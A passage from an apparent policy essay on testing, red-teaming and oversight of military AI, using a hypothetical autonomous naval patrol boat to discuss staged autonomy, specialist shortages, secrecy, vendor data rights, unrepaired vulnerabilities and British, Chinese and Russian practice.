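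Steckler reaches a similar view in his Carnegie study, which lists testing as one of eight kinds of barrier to military AI. He wants the Pentagon to modernise testing and oversight rather than eliminate them, and to invest in red teams and test environments. He argues that deep cuts to the test office could slow adoption by weakening trust in the machines. He also thinks a total war would remove most of the barriers, but perhaps too late to build the drones and train people to use them. His evidence comes from his Army service, interviews and a case study of drones, so it is better for identifying obstacles than for measuring how much each one matters.

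This position fits what happens to fielded systems better than the other two. Some weaknesses appear only when crews form habits, fleets grow or enemies respond, so the navy has to learn from use. But the position also has problems. Shanahan asks the department to prove that a system works long before deployment, which is hard to reconcile with fielding it to learn. A ban on first use in combat would also have kept Ukrainian units from trying equipment at the front, where some American firms greatly improved their products.

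The navy could meet the need for both proof and learning by giving the patrol boat more freedom in steps. The boat might start in home waters with a crewed launch nearby, then patrol alone by day, and later at night. A red team would attack it at each step, and the navy would decide beforehand which results would send it back a step. Urgent need could justify skipping a step, provided a named commander took responsibility for the extra risk.

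This works only if crews keep to the limits and a red team is available to test the boat. If a navy fields the boat early and then cannot find a red team, it has in practice chosen speed over testing.

### Too few specialists, too many secrets

A red team for an autonomous boat needs people who understand learned models, radio, software and naval tactics, and few people know even two of these well. In *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* (Air & Space Forces Magazine), Shanahan says the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test AI or any software that changes constantly. A later commentary in War on the Rocks supports the removal of old barriers to AI but questions whether the Pentagon can evaluate what it deploys.

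Fast-track purchases get less attention from the specialists. In February 2026 DOT&E oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier" route, which is meant to deliver within five years. Its staff told GAO they feared the services might use this route to avoid operational testing. This is plausible, but GAO did not report a proven case.

Secrecy keeps findings from people who need them. If a red team finds that a pattern fools the patrol boat's vision model, the same pattern may fool a drone whose engineers aren't cleared to read the report. DOT&E staff lost some of their secure workspace in the reorganisation, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

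In May 2026, a House subcommittee proposed a remedy in its part of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Programmes would have to report AI incidents and vulnerabilities promptly to one official, who would decide whether each needed a response from a local unit, the programme or the whole department. Contractors and troops who reported in good faith would be protected from retaliation. The House passed its version of the wider bill 216 to 212 in July, according to the watchdog group POGO, but as of mid-September the House and Senate had not negotiated a final text.

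The proposal resembles the systems airline pilots use to report near misses, and it would let one programme learn from another's mistakes. But a central list of unrepaired weaknesses would be valuable to spies, so the official would have to share lessons without sharing the details of each system. The proposal also covers only AI systems and related components, so it might exclude a badly chosen return-to-base rule in ordinary code.

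### Vendors' models and unrepaired findings

Companies often control what a red team most needs to see, such as a vision model's settings and training data. A vendor might also change a model that runs on its own servers, so the version the team attacked no longer exists. Companies have legitimate reasons for caution, since a leaked model would hurt their business and help attackers.

The Department of War has ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use" and that programme managers require open interfaces, documented well enough for another company to connect its own parts. The interfaces should also help a red team, because it can feed false data into one module at a time. But permission to use a model does not include permission to examine its training data or to share a red team's findings. The navy would have to write those rights into the contract before it buys, while it still has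 some bargaining power.

Even the government can lose access to its own test results. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research institute, managed DOT&E's test data under contract. When the 2025 order stopped that work, DOT&E staff lost access to the data for about two months. GAO has since suggested that Congress consider whether the Pentagon needs its own data store.

Known weaknesses can also go unrepaired. In one case from GAO's 2018 review, testers reassessed a weapon and found that its developers had corrected only one of the 20 vulnerabilities from the previous assessment. A programme manager with a fixed budget may sensibly leave some flaws alone, but it is a problem when flaws remain because nobody decided whether to fix them.

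The House subcommittee's proposal would deal with part of this. For the most serious AI weaknesses, those that need a department-wide response, it would require a written plan and a check that the protective measures were in place before the system continued operating. The navy could apply a similar rule to every serious finding on the patrol boat. Either an engineer would repair the weakness by a set date and the red team would attack it again, or a named official would sign a decision to leave it unrepaired.

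### Britain, China and Russia

British rules put more weight on named individuals. JSP 936, the directive on dependable AI that the UK Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, requires each major defence organisation to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. The directive applies throughout a system's life, and projects with greater ethical risks need approval from more senior people. British military aviation also has "duty holders", who are personally accountable for risks to life and must keep them as low as reasonably practicable.

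A British patrol boat would therefore come under these rules even if it carried no weapon, whereas the American senior reviews apply only to weapons. A named officer is also harder for a programme to overlook than a general duty to manage risk. But the officer can still approve a vulnerable boat on poor evidence, and the officer's independence depends on who supplies that evidence. There seems to be no public record of how often British red teams attack fielded autonomous systems, or of an officer stopping a project because of what a red team found. This comparison covers only the rules, so it cannot show which country's machines are safer.

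Public evidence on China and Russia is lacking, even about their rules. Shanahan writes that both are committed to accelerating their work on autonomous weapons but does not say how they test those weapons. Nobody outside those governments can say with confidence who accepts the remaining risk, whether independent red teams exist, or what happens to their findings. An American official who wants to cut testing because rivals test less is guessing. If the guess is right, those rivals may be fielding machines with weaknesses that an American red team could find.
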